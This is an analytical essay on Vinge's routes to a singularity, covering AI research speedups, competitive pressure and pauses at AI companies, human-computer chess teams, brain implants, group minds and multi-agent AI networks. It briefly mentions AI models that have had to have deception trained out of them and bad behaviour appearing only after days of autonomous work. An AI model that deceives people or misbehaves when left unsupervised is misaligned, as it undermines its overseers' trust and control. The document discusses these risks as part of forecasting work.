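Whether software improvements alone could cause runaway AI progress on a nearly fixed stock of chips depends largely on how far thinking can replace experiments. *TasteVal* offers some evidence for both sides.

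An AI that chooses experiments twice as well as an expert gets as much from one hour of chip time as the expert gets from two, so better choices have the same effect as more computing power. More thinking seems to help too. In one setup, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while it waited for an experiment, until the experiment finished or it had written at least 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words). This made it about 1.38 times as efficient, although the margin of error includes no gain.

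An AI could also skip experiments whose results it can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The simplest method was to guess that each score would equal the one before it. Some error is unavoidable, since repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of the simple guess and this unavoidable error, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

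There are two good reasons to doubt that this can go on for long. First, *TasteVal* does not count the computing power that the Researcher uses to think, and on a fixed stock of chips, more thinking would leave less for experiments. Second, good taste can only raise efficiency so far. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score, and any method of reaching it includes at least one training run of an hour. Even an AI that chose the right experiment first would then be only 40 times as efficient as the expert. An AI that started at 2.3 times the expert's efficiency and doubled every three months would reach that limit in about a year. Further progress would have to come from harder goals or better methods.

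Scale is another difficulty, because a method that works on one chip may fail on the many thousands of chips that leading companies use to train models. Chen and colleagues point out that some kinds of bad behavior may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days. Researchers would need many long runs to study such behavior, and better research taste would not shorten those runs.

Limited computing power would probably slow a software runaway and eventually stop it, but none of this evidence shows that it would stop one early. Even if the ceiling in the example applied everywhere, the rise from 2.3 to 40 would make AI experiments about 17 times more efficient, a very large change for a single year.

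### Whether competition makes it unavoidable

Vinge believed that if a singularity was possible, nothing could prevent it. Progress would continue, he wrote, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation bring such economic, military or even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He had already used this idea in "Bookworm, Run!", where the general gives up on a ban when he learns about the Soviets' dog.

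The argument is a good reason to expect a ban in one country to fail. It is weaker against an agreement that binds all the rivals, because then nobody gains an advantage by delaying compliance. Vinge dismissed such an agreement without explaining why it would fail. Competition might also make an event likely without determining whether it happens in five years or fifty, which would matter a great deal to anyone trying to prepare.

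In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI progress. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

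At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei proposed a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

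So a company near the front of the race can choose to slow down, which counts against the strongest version of Vinge's claim. But the estimated effects of slowing down are small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculated them with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made similar calculations with the same model.

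| Measure | Delay according to Lifland | Delay according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| One main training run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | No figure |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days for superintelligence |

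The six-week delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during it. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, but researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of figures broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because they come from the same forecasting model.

Amodei had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", far more than 126 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

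Amodei (2026) accepts much of Vinge's reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also describes how competition can encourage caution. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, but if he is right, companies compete for staff and public trust as well as for speed, which Vinge's argument leaves out.

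Lifland thinks a pause is possible. He recommends stopping AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. Nobody has tried this, so Vinge's prediction that even frightened governments would press on remains untested.

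Lifland also prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research over blocking particular models. How well such limits would work depends on who is right about bottlenecks. If progress needs many experiments, governments could slow it by restricting chips, which come from a small number of factories. If software can keep improving itself on the chips that companies already have, the same limits would slow progress much less.

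## People made smarter by computers and biology

In 1993 Vinge thought intelligence amplification was probably an easier way to create superhuman minds than AI. He used the term for raising people's abilities with computers, brain implants or biology. He argued that in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved." Vision, movement and common sense had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers could build on them without first working out what people really are.

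Vinge also thought computers were already making people smarter, mostly unnoticed. He considered any improvement in how people find and share information to be, in some sense, an increase in intelligence. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

The argument compares where each approach starts, which is little evidence of how far it can go. In 1800 a horse breeder was much closer to a fast vehicle than any engineer was, but horses had little room for improvement. Vinge proposed several projects to amplify human intelligence, and two of them, chess teams and brain implants, are specific enough to compare with what happened.

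### Chess teams

By 1993, chess programs could beat almost everyone. Vinge asked how much work had gone into helping a person use that power "to get something even better", and suggested that some tournaments should admit teams that paired people with computers.

After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov wondered what would happen if people and computers played chess as partners. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". In June 1998, five years after Vinge's essay on the singularity, he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each of them had a computer to consult. According to Ozymandias (2019), a player who posts under that name, the León experiment lasted until 2002 and featured only elite players. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments on the internet let anyone enter with any kind of help,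 with prizes totaling $132,000. Players call a team of a person and a computer a centaur.

The first of these tournaments produced the best-known story about amplification. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs with three computers beat teams of strong grandmasters. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated around 2500 or higher. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75%. Skill at using computers apparently mattered more than skill at chess, at least in that tournament.

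Two years later the human advantage was harder to see. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes a qualifying event with 112 participants, which a program running on 32 processors won without human help. About half the participants let their programs play alone, as did five of the ten who qualified for the final. Human-computer teams therefore qualified at about the same rate as unaided programs.

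The most useful figures come from *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), which reports 96 games between centaurs (people playing with the help of chess programs) and unaided programs in the tournament's first 18 rounds. The centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59. They scored about 56% of the points, which corresponds to an advantage of about 40 rating points. By comparison, *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) put the best program almost 450 points above any human. The centaurs' lead could be partly luck, since two equally strong sides would split the decisive games at least this unevenly about one time in ten. Against a privately developed program on powerful hardware, the centaurs only broke even, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

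The human players helped by deciding how long to think, having the program search critical lines more deeply, and choosing between moves it rated equally. They also lost time and made mistakes. In one game, a player missed a winning attack after trusting several programs that rated the position as a draw. In later tests, one of those programs found the attack in three minutes.

Human help stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program they like. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes beating the Russian champion in a 2017 tournament with a new move that looked at first as if it lost a piece. He says such finds became very rare after programs began to use neural networks. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports only one win in 120 games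 of the final that Edwards won, which ran from 2020 to 2022. That count excludes a clerical error and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all of them.

So human help probably still made chess programs slightly stronger in 2014 and had almost stopped doing so by 2022. It is hard to be more exact because chess is very probably a draw with perfect play. Once everyone has a nearly perfect program, a person who still adds something will rarely win because of it.

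*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, suggests that the human contribution can shift from judging positions to directing programs that increasingly work by themselves. But programs can direct other programs too. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person's usual task was to decide which program to follow when they disagreed, and a program now makes that choice. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired a strong chess program with one that imitates human players. The pair had a lot of potential to outplay either partner, which suggests that human-style moves still have some value. A neural network with no chess expertise learned when to use each partner and did this better than the expert in the experiment, so a team may benefit from a human style of play without including a human.

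### Teams outside chess

Chess has fixed rules and an upper limit on how well anyone can play, so other kinds of work could turn out differently. Researchers distinguish augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than a person alone, from synergy, in which the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Vinge's proposal for chess teams was about synergy, since he wanted the teams to play better than the programs.

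*AutoAnalysis* (2026), the latest and largest meta-analysis, finds augmentation but no synergy on average. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat about 70% of people working alone. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better partner working alone. This method slightly understates how well teams do by comparison, because the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to be inflated by chance.

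The same group's earlier meta-analysis found a shortfall of 0.23. That is within the new figure's margin of error, which runs from 0.18 to 0.52, so teams have not clearly become worse.

A person advised by an AI can do worse than the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The people evidently gained from the AI's advice, but they also rejected some of it when it was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, found that teams tended to do better than their stronger member when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. If that pattern holds, such gains will become rarer as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

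Results vary widely between studies, and some teams do achieve synergy. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and models make different kinds of errors. Suppose three advisers are each right 80% of the time. A majority vote is also right 80% of the time if they always make the same mistakes, but about 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent. A weaker partner can therefore still help, although the benefit shrinks as the gap in accuracy grows.

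People may also keep an advantage in work that nobody can score quickly. For example, they did better than AI models in Baig and colleagues' test of safety proposals. While that advantage lasts, research directors with good judgment about such work could still improve on what AI does alone.

### Links into the brain

Vinge's other testable proposal was a direct connection between brain and computer. He thought a slow link might work even if the electrodes were not placed very precisely, because the brain could learn to use whatever connection it had. He wrote that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. He estimated that a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second.

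A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and an implant's bit rate depends on what one counts. An implant with 1,000 electrodes, each read 20,000 times a second at 10 bits a reading, produces 200 million bits of raw data per second. The user meant to communicate almost none of that, so researchers usually count the user's choices instead. The user moves a cursor to one target in a grid, and each correct choice is worth roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of targets, or 10 bits for 1,024 targets. Each wrong choice cancels a right one. Someone who makes 48 choices a minute, all correct, communicates 8 bits per second.

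Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, reported that rate for its first patient in 2024. Its engineers scored about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse. Implants that decode attempted speech reach a similar rate. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Davis, described a paralyzed man who had used one at home for almost two years, at about 56 words a minute. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, because each letter is fairly easy to guess from the ones before it, so 56 words a minute is about 6 bits per second.

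Paradromics, another implant company, reported more than 200 bits per second in 2025, but in sheep. Its researchers played sequences of tones to the animals and identified the tones from activity in the hearing area of the brain. The figure measures how much information the device can read from the brain, not the speed of deliberate communication.

| Link | Approximate bits per second | What the figure counts |
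|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, 2025 | 6 | Words a patient tried to say |
| Neuralink's first patient, 2024 | 8 | Correct choices with a cursor |
| Ordinary mouse | 10 | Correct choices with a cursor |
| Vinge's figure for stroke patients | 100 | Not specified |
| Paradromics in sheep, 2025 | 200 | Tones recovered from brain activity |
| Vinge's figure for the optic nerve | 1,000,000 | Capacity of the link |

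Vinge was right that a slow link would be useful, and patients benefit from less than a tenth of the rate he mentioned. For healthy people, the comparison with the mouse matters more. A fast typist at 100 words a minute also produces about 10 bits per second, so an implant that only matches the speed of hands adds nothing for someone whose hands work. A better implant might exceed that rate, but only if people can decide what they want to say or do faster than they do now, which nobody has shown.

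Engineers are still far from sending a million bits per second in the other direction, from computer to brain. The most successful recent device is PRIMA, a chip with 378 pixels that surgeons place under the retina. In a trial published in October 2025, it restored some reading ability to people who had lost their central vision. If every pixel switched on or off 30 times a second, the chip would deliver about 11,000 bits per second, or about 1% of Vinge's figure.

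Even the full million would do little for a sighted person. A screen already provides a fast connection from a computer to the optic nerve, and the viewer is limited by how quickly they understand what they see. Vinge seems to have recognized part of this problem, because he said that adding a fast link to the brain's existing paths would be "vastly more intractable". He suggested giving animal embryos an electrode grid while their brains were still forming, so that the brain could grow around it. A person who received such a grid would still take about twenty years to grow up.

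### Biological enhancement

The time children take to grow up limits most attempts to raise intelligence through biology. Drugs can act on adults at once, but those available now have small effects on healthy people. Larger changes would probably require choosing or editing embryos. A child conceived in 2027 would be 25 in 2052, more than twenty years after 2030, the latest date Vinge gave for the singularity in 1993. Parents or doctors would also have to wait until then to find out how well the method had worked.

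Researchers might eventually shorten the cycle by growing eggs and sperm from embryonic cells and repeating the selection over several generations in the laboratory. They would not have to raise children between generations, but the last embryo would still have to grow into an adult. By comparison, AI models went from far behind human experts at choosing experiments to ahead of them within about three years of GPT-4's release, before a child conceived at that time would have started school.

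### Whether amplification is safer

Vinge thought amplification might help produce a soft takeoff. In 2005 he said that it might not slow the transition, but it could let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, and many thoughtful people could watch and offer advice. In 2010 he paraphrased the science-fiction writer David Brin's view that the computer parts would supply processing power and the human part would supply desires and goals. The values would then come from a person, so nobody would have to work out how to give a separate machine good values.

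The main objection is that people's values are not reliably good. In 1993 Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer route, but one of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a machine built from nothing might be much more benign. His friend Mike Gannis later called this inheritance "millions of years of bloody baggage", and joked that he would trust only himself to become a god first. Vinge accepted the objection. By 2010 he thought that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, but that it could also proceed gradually.

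The comparison with machines looks weaker now than it did in 1993. Today's AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing rather than starting from nothing, and researchers already have to train deception out of some of them. Evolution also gave people sympathy and a sense of fairness, which a machine might lack.

Some technologies are more likely than others to create an elite. Software can spread at little cost, and the people who used it to win a 2005 freestyle chess tournament were amateurs. Brain surgery and embryo selection would probably reach fewer people, at least at first. Vinge recommended spreading the benefits as widely as possible. He also recommended encouraging public research, because he thought nobody could ban secret military work.

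Vinge's own argument about competition raises a more serious difficulty. Amplification is safer only while people remain part of the system and have a real say in it. If an AI does better alone than with a human partner, a company or an army gains an advantage by removing the person. Vinge thought such advantages made bans on automation futile, and the same pressure would work against keeping people involved once they no longer help.

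### Whether it could come first

Vinge's definition includes people who become superhuman, so enhancing people could in principle cause a singularity, but it probably won't do so before AI does. Brain implants still transmit information no faster than a computer mouse, and biological enhancement would take decades. Computers outside the body help people most, but the more capable they become, the less the person adds. If the AI did nearly all the thinking in a superhuman team, the result would be hard to distinguish from the AI trigger. Nobody can copy a brain or run it a thousand times faster, either of which would help intelligence grow at a runaway pace.

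The order could change if governments stopped AI development for several decades and allowed work on implants and embryos to continue. A pause of a few months or years would be too short.

Amplification is also already affecting the timing by helping people improve AI, the competing trigger. The participants in METR's pilot study worked faster with a newer AI model, which made them amplified people in Vinge's sense, and their task was to speed up the training of AI.

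## Networks that become minds

Intelligence amplification can also work on whole populations. In 1993 Vinge thought the internet, as a tool that combined people and machines, was advancing faster than any other kind of amplification and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He imagined such a network waking up. He and later writers have used this image for four ideas, each with its own test:

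- A group mind consists of people whom computers connect so closely that they work on problems as one thinker. It would have woken up if it could outdo the best individual at every kind of intellectual work, including work that people normally do alone.
- The internet itself might become a mind, with people as its users and not its parts. It would have woken up if it solved hard problems that neither its users nor its programmers had solved.
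- Digital Gaia would have woken up if the processors and sensors in ordinary objects together formed plans that no single device or central computer had formed.
- A team of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would have woken up if it had a general or superhuman ability that none of its members had.

All four tests measure competence, but the phrase "wake up" also suggests consciousness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if consciousness is purely physical, the United States is probably conscious, because it takes in information and responds to its surroundings much as an animal does. Even if he is right, consciousness would not make the country better at designing computers, and as with Searle's Chinese room, only what the network can do matters for a singularity.

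### Vinge's group minds

Vinge's example in 1993 was USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups older than the web. System administrators used it to help one another, and Vinge suspected that without this "group mind" the computers of the day would become too complex to keep running. USENET made experts better at their jobs, as a good library does, but it was nowhere near superhuman.

In 2012 he gave a talk on the subject at Singularity University, a training organization in California. According to *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds*, an account by his host, he meant all the technologies that let ordinary people solve problems together at a new speed and scale. He treated group minds as new kinds of animal and classified them by features such as these:

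- Origin: someone designs the group from above, or it grows from below.
- Goal: narrow, as when volunteers sort photographs, or broad, as in a political movement.
- Size and lifetime: from two members to all seven billion people then alive, and from a few seconds to "forever", which he jokingly put at ten years.
- Agility: how quickly the group responds and changes its plans.
- Governance: the members vote, a charismatic leader or a company takes charge, or another group runs this one as a puppet. In some groups the members would not even know that they belonged.
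- Danger: how fast the group recruits, whether it steals or kills, and how enemies could attack it, for example by infiltration or false information.

Under this classification, even a couple with a shared calendar is a group mind, so most group minds are not superhuman. Vinge was most interested in the largest ones with the broadest goals, which he called populisms. He expected computer support to make the public the most powerful intellectual player from 2013 to 2019. That forecast has held up less well than his warning that a government might encourage a nationalistic group mind in a large country and then lose control of it.

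Wikipedia had made him more optimistic. Ten years earlier, he would have expected vandals to cripple such a project, because breaking things is easier than making them. Its success suggested to him that a large, good-natured group could keep ahead of the vandals.

In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, a talk later that year, Vinge (2012) gave examples of what crowds had done. In an online game about folding proteins, some players with no training in biology did better than molecular biologists. Volunteers finished an analysis of astronomical data in 100 hours that the organizers had expected to take a year. Both tasks were narrow, and by his account much of the network's contribution in the protein game was to find a few gifted individuals.

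Vinge had already named the main limit on group minds in 2010. The human side has only "a few billion people, no matter how effective the networks", he wrote, while the machine side has much more room to grow. This would limit any runaway that depended on adding people. UNESCO counted about nine million full-time researchers in 2018. If all eight billion people became researchers, the number would rise roughly 900-fold, or slightly less than ten doublings, and then stop. After that, better networks could still help each person contribute more.

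### Metaman and the global brain

Vinge referred more than once to *Metaman* (1993), in which the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that humanity and its machines already form a single living thing. In Stock's comparison, trade moves materials around the planet as blood moves them around a body, and telecommunications serve as nerves. This describes civilization as it is, so it doesn't imply that anything superhuman is about to appear. Vinge used Metaman as an example of a group mind on the largest scale.

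Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and communication, has done more to explain how such a system could learn. He uses "global brain" for the intelligence that emerges from all the people and machines that the internet connects. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen proposed that the web could learn much as a brain is thought to, by strengthening the connections it uses:

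1. When many readers go from page A to page B, the link from A to B becomes stronger and moves up the list on page A.
2. The system also strengthens the link from B back to A, in case the connection is useful in both directions.
3. When readers often go from A to B and then to C, the system adds a direct link from A to C.

They tried these rules on a network of 150 common English nouns. The links were random at first, but visitors' choices gradually connected words with related meanings. No single visitor planned the result, so the network as a whole had learned something. But all the understanding came from the visitors, who already knew which words belonged together. This form of the global brain is a group mind, and Vinge's limit on the number of people applies to it too.

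### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

Psychologists have looked for something like a mind in much smaller groups. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether the same is true of groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgments, then played checkers against a computer.

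Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the differences in their scores. If the five main tasks had been unrelated, the largest factor would have accounted for about 20%, or up to about 28% by chance. A group's score on this factor, which the researchers named c, had a correlation of 0.52 with its result at checkers, compared with 0.18 for its members' average intelligence. A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, found much the same pattern.

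Across the two studies, c was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. The intelligence of a group's cleverest member correlated with c at only 0.19. This suggests that better ways of working together might raise a group's ability even if its members stay the same, which is what Vinge hoped networks would do.

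Later results are mixed. A meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl and others, including some of the original team, pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups, and c accounted for 44% of the differences. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that it included only studies by Riedl and his co-authors. They tested 29 groups of students and found two factors, which resembled knowledge and reasoning, although the sample was too small to settle the question. They also cite work by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, in which the members' own intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. An earlier meta-analysis, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), put the correlation between c and performance on other group tasks at 0.26, half the original figure for checkers.

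Even if c is real, it compares groups with other groups, so it does not show that a group can outdo its best member. Groups of two to five people are also poor evidence about billions of people.

### Kasparov against the World

A chess game in 1999 tested a much larger group. Kasparov, still world champion, played White against anyone who voted on Black's moves on a Microsoft website. Each side had 24 hours per move. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and four young experts recommended moves to them. Kasparov won after 62 moves but said he had put more effort into this game than into any other.

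Voting alone probably does not explain why the World did so well. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov had beaten a crowd of internet voters in 32 moves, though those voters had just minutes for each move. The 1999 team had time to argue and a forum to do it in. One of the experts, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, found a new idea on the tenth move. She then turned the forum's analysis into recommendations that the voters usually followed. When her advice on move 58 did not appear in time, they chose a different move and resigned soon afterward.

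The World played far better than almost any of its members could have played alone, but it still lost to one man. The team depended heavily on one person to combine its members' ideas, and many members used chess programs, so some of the skill came from software. The game was also unusually easy to organize, since everyone on the team had the same goal and only one decision to make each day.

### Why groups of people have not run away

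Most groups have to coordinate much more than that. A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. Eight people make 28 pairs, 32 people make 496, and eight billion make about 3 × 10¹⁹. Organizations avoid most of these conversations by appointing managers, but each manager can understand only part of what everyone else knows. Computers can carry the messages almost for free, but someone still has to read them.

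A large group may not have consistent goals either, even if every member does. Suppose three people rank projects A, B and C. One prefers them in the order A, B, C, another in the order B, C, A, and the third in the order C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group therefore has no consistent ranking, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. A group can still solve problems without a consistent ranking, as markets do when they set prices, but it would have trouble carrying out a long plan to improve itself.

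Organizations are also superhuman in some respects. A large company can design an airliner, which no individual could do alone. Vinge accepted a similar idea in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If that were enough for a singularity, one would have happened long ago. His stricter 2007 definition avoids this problem because it requires surpassing people in every intellectual respect, which no company does.

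Companies have not set off runaway improvement because they improve without making their members more capable. A company that designs a better computer can use it to design the next one, but the people directing the work are no smarter than before and not much more numerous. The gains from better organization resemble the one-time gains in ability that Hanson describes.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, take a more favorable view. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. These examples are a good reason to take networks seriously as a source of new abilities, but the changes spread over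 centuries or longer, far more slowly than Vinge had in mind.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about people and networks. He thought better networks and organizations might eventually produce a weak form of superintelligence, strongest on problems that divide easily into parts. But he thought they would more probably help people solve problems a little faster, including the problem of building AI.

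### The internet and Digital Gaia

The internet has billions of connections, but connections alone do not make a mind. Evolution and learning gave brains their abilities by keeping useful patterns of connection and discarding others. The internet's equipment passes packets of data from one address to another, and nothing in that process rewards the network for understanding what the packets contain.

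Bostrom considered it more plausible that programmers would keep adding better search, better software agents and better ways for those agents to interact. The resulting system might lack only one ingredient, and it could quickly become superintelligent once somebody added it. He noted that this scenario merges with the ordinary path through AI.

Something like it has partly happened. Companies train AI models on text from the web, and Evans and colleagues describe each model as a compressed record of human communication. But the ability is in the models, which keep it when disconnected from the internet.

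Digital Gaia needs objects with processors that let them identify and locate themselves and communicate with nearby objects. In his talk on first movers, Vinge guessed that the world was about 5% of the way there. Once every artifact had such a processor, he said, "reality itself would wake up". This idea frightened him more than his other triggers because he expected such a world to be as unstable as financial markets.

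The comparison with markets holds even if the networked devices have no intelligence. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, while trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. If doors, cars and water pumps reacted to one another in the same way, they could do great harm.

Around 20 billion devices are now connected, but they show little sign of thinking together. In 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to take over several hundred thousand cameras, routers and other devices, then used them to knock major websites offline. The devices acted together only because a few people commanded them, so in Vinge's classification they were puppets. Most small devices also have little computing power. If such a network did become intelligent, most of the thinking would probably happen in data centers, while the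 devices would gather information and carry out physical actions.

### Dividing work among AI agents

A team of AI agents avoids the limit on human members because a company can start another agent whenever it has the computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

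They organized the teams in four ways: the agents worked separately and pooled their answers, reported to a coordinator, discussed the work with one another, or both reported to a coordinator and discussed the work. Each team had the same total thinking budget as the single agent. The table compares the teams' success rates with the single agent's.

| Task | Success of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
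|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 80.8% better | 57% better |
| Web research | 31.8% | 9.2% better | 35% worse |
| Office work | 62.9% | 5.6% better | 11% worse |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 1.7% better | 19.2% worse |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 2.1% worse | 14.9% worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 39.1% worse | 70.0% worse |

The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was close to zero. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, so there was nothing to divide. One agent looked up a recipe and another checked materials that everyone could already see, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

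Messages and replies also increased faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about seven turns on average, and Kim and colleagues project about 157 for a team of ten. They tested teams of up to nine, and one of Google's weaker models did best with seven agents and worse with more. Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time. If that holds for newer models, teamwork will add less to a given task as agents improve at it, much as human partners came to add less to chess programs.

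Kim and colleagues tested whether it helps to split a fixed amount of thinking among several agents, but judging whether a network of agents could produce runaway growth requires knowing how much a team gains when each new agent brings its own computing power. A company with spare chips might accept a lot of waste to finish a project sooner.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave eight web-programming projects to teams of 1 to 32 agents without holding the total number of tokens fixed. Tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents and then rose, while the total rose throughout. The experiment measured token use and not the quality of the programs, so eight is not necessarily the best team size. An agent may also use fewer tokens because it has less to do.

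### Two million agents without a conversation

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, was much closer to the idea of a network that might wake up by itself. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), the technology press announced the arrival of human-level AI and within days was reporting that people could pose as agents.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, checked whether Moltbook's more than two million agents were cleverer together than alone. They planted agents of their own, which looked like ordinary members, and had them post three kinds of problem:

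- They posted 2,158 very difficult exam questions. Only 35 received any comments, and for 4 of those at least one comment contained the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, solved 7 of the same 35.
- They posted 103 school mathematics problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Other agents ignored 93 of the problems. Of 12 attempts at the remaining ten, 11 were correct.
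- They asked agents to continue a simple count, such as 2, 4, 6. Of 50 posts, 35 received no answer, and only 6 of the 17 replies gave a correct next number.

The mathematics problems are the most informative because agents that tried to combine the facts nearly always succeeded. Agents seldom tried, however, and nobody had given them a reason to. The experiment is good evidence that many capable agents will not become a greater mind merely by sharing a website, but it is much weaker evidence about agents with a common task.

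Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, found that 93.5% of posts on Moltbook received no reply. They blame the structure of the conversations, in which a few popular agents broadcast to many others that never talk to one another. About two-thirds of the agents showed at least one sign of being coordinated puppet accounts.

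The experiments by Lu and colleagues do not fully support their conclusion that the connections between agents matter more than the agents' intelligence. The researchers put 22 AI models into the same patterns of conversation. Their measure of how equally members took part barely changed from one model to another, which is unsurprising because they had fixed the patterns. But the agents' behavior varied widely. Under identical conditions, almost none of the agents running one model adopted a proposed norm, while almost all of those running another did.

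Their simpler simulations are more relevant to a sudden awakening. When agents met in threes and followed the majority, a norm that began with 5% of them almost died out, but one that began with 15% spread to 97%. So a small change in a network's starting conditions can make it change abruptly. But the simulation measured agreement, and agents can agree without the network becoming more intelligent.

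### Network trigger or AI trigger

Some researchers nevertheless expect general intelligence to appear first in a population of agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. They expect companies to prefer cheap specialist agents to one expensive general model, and these specialists could hire one another. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, another searches for documents, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyzes them.

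Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognizing a patchwork AGI by whether the network routinely solves problems that none of its members could solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects to count as general. Its ability might grow gradually, or jump when somebody introduces a better program for assigning the work. Either way, it might have no clear moment of arrival, and people might not notice it at once.

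The financial report is a weak example of a new ability, because the agents mostly lack only one another's tools, and a single agent with all the tools might do the whole job. The hypothesis therefore depends on specialists staying much cheaper than general models, or on general models continuing to have serious gaps. Single models have become far more capable since Tomašev and colleagues wrote, which makes it less likely that a patchwork of agents will reach general intelligence first.

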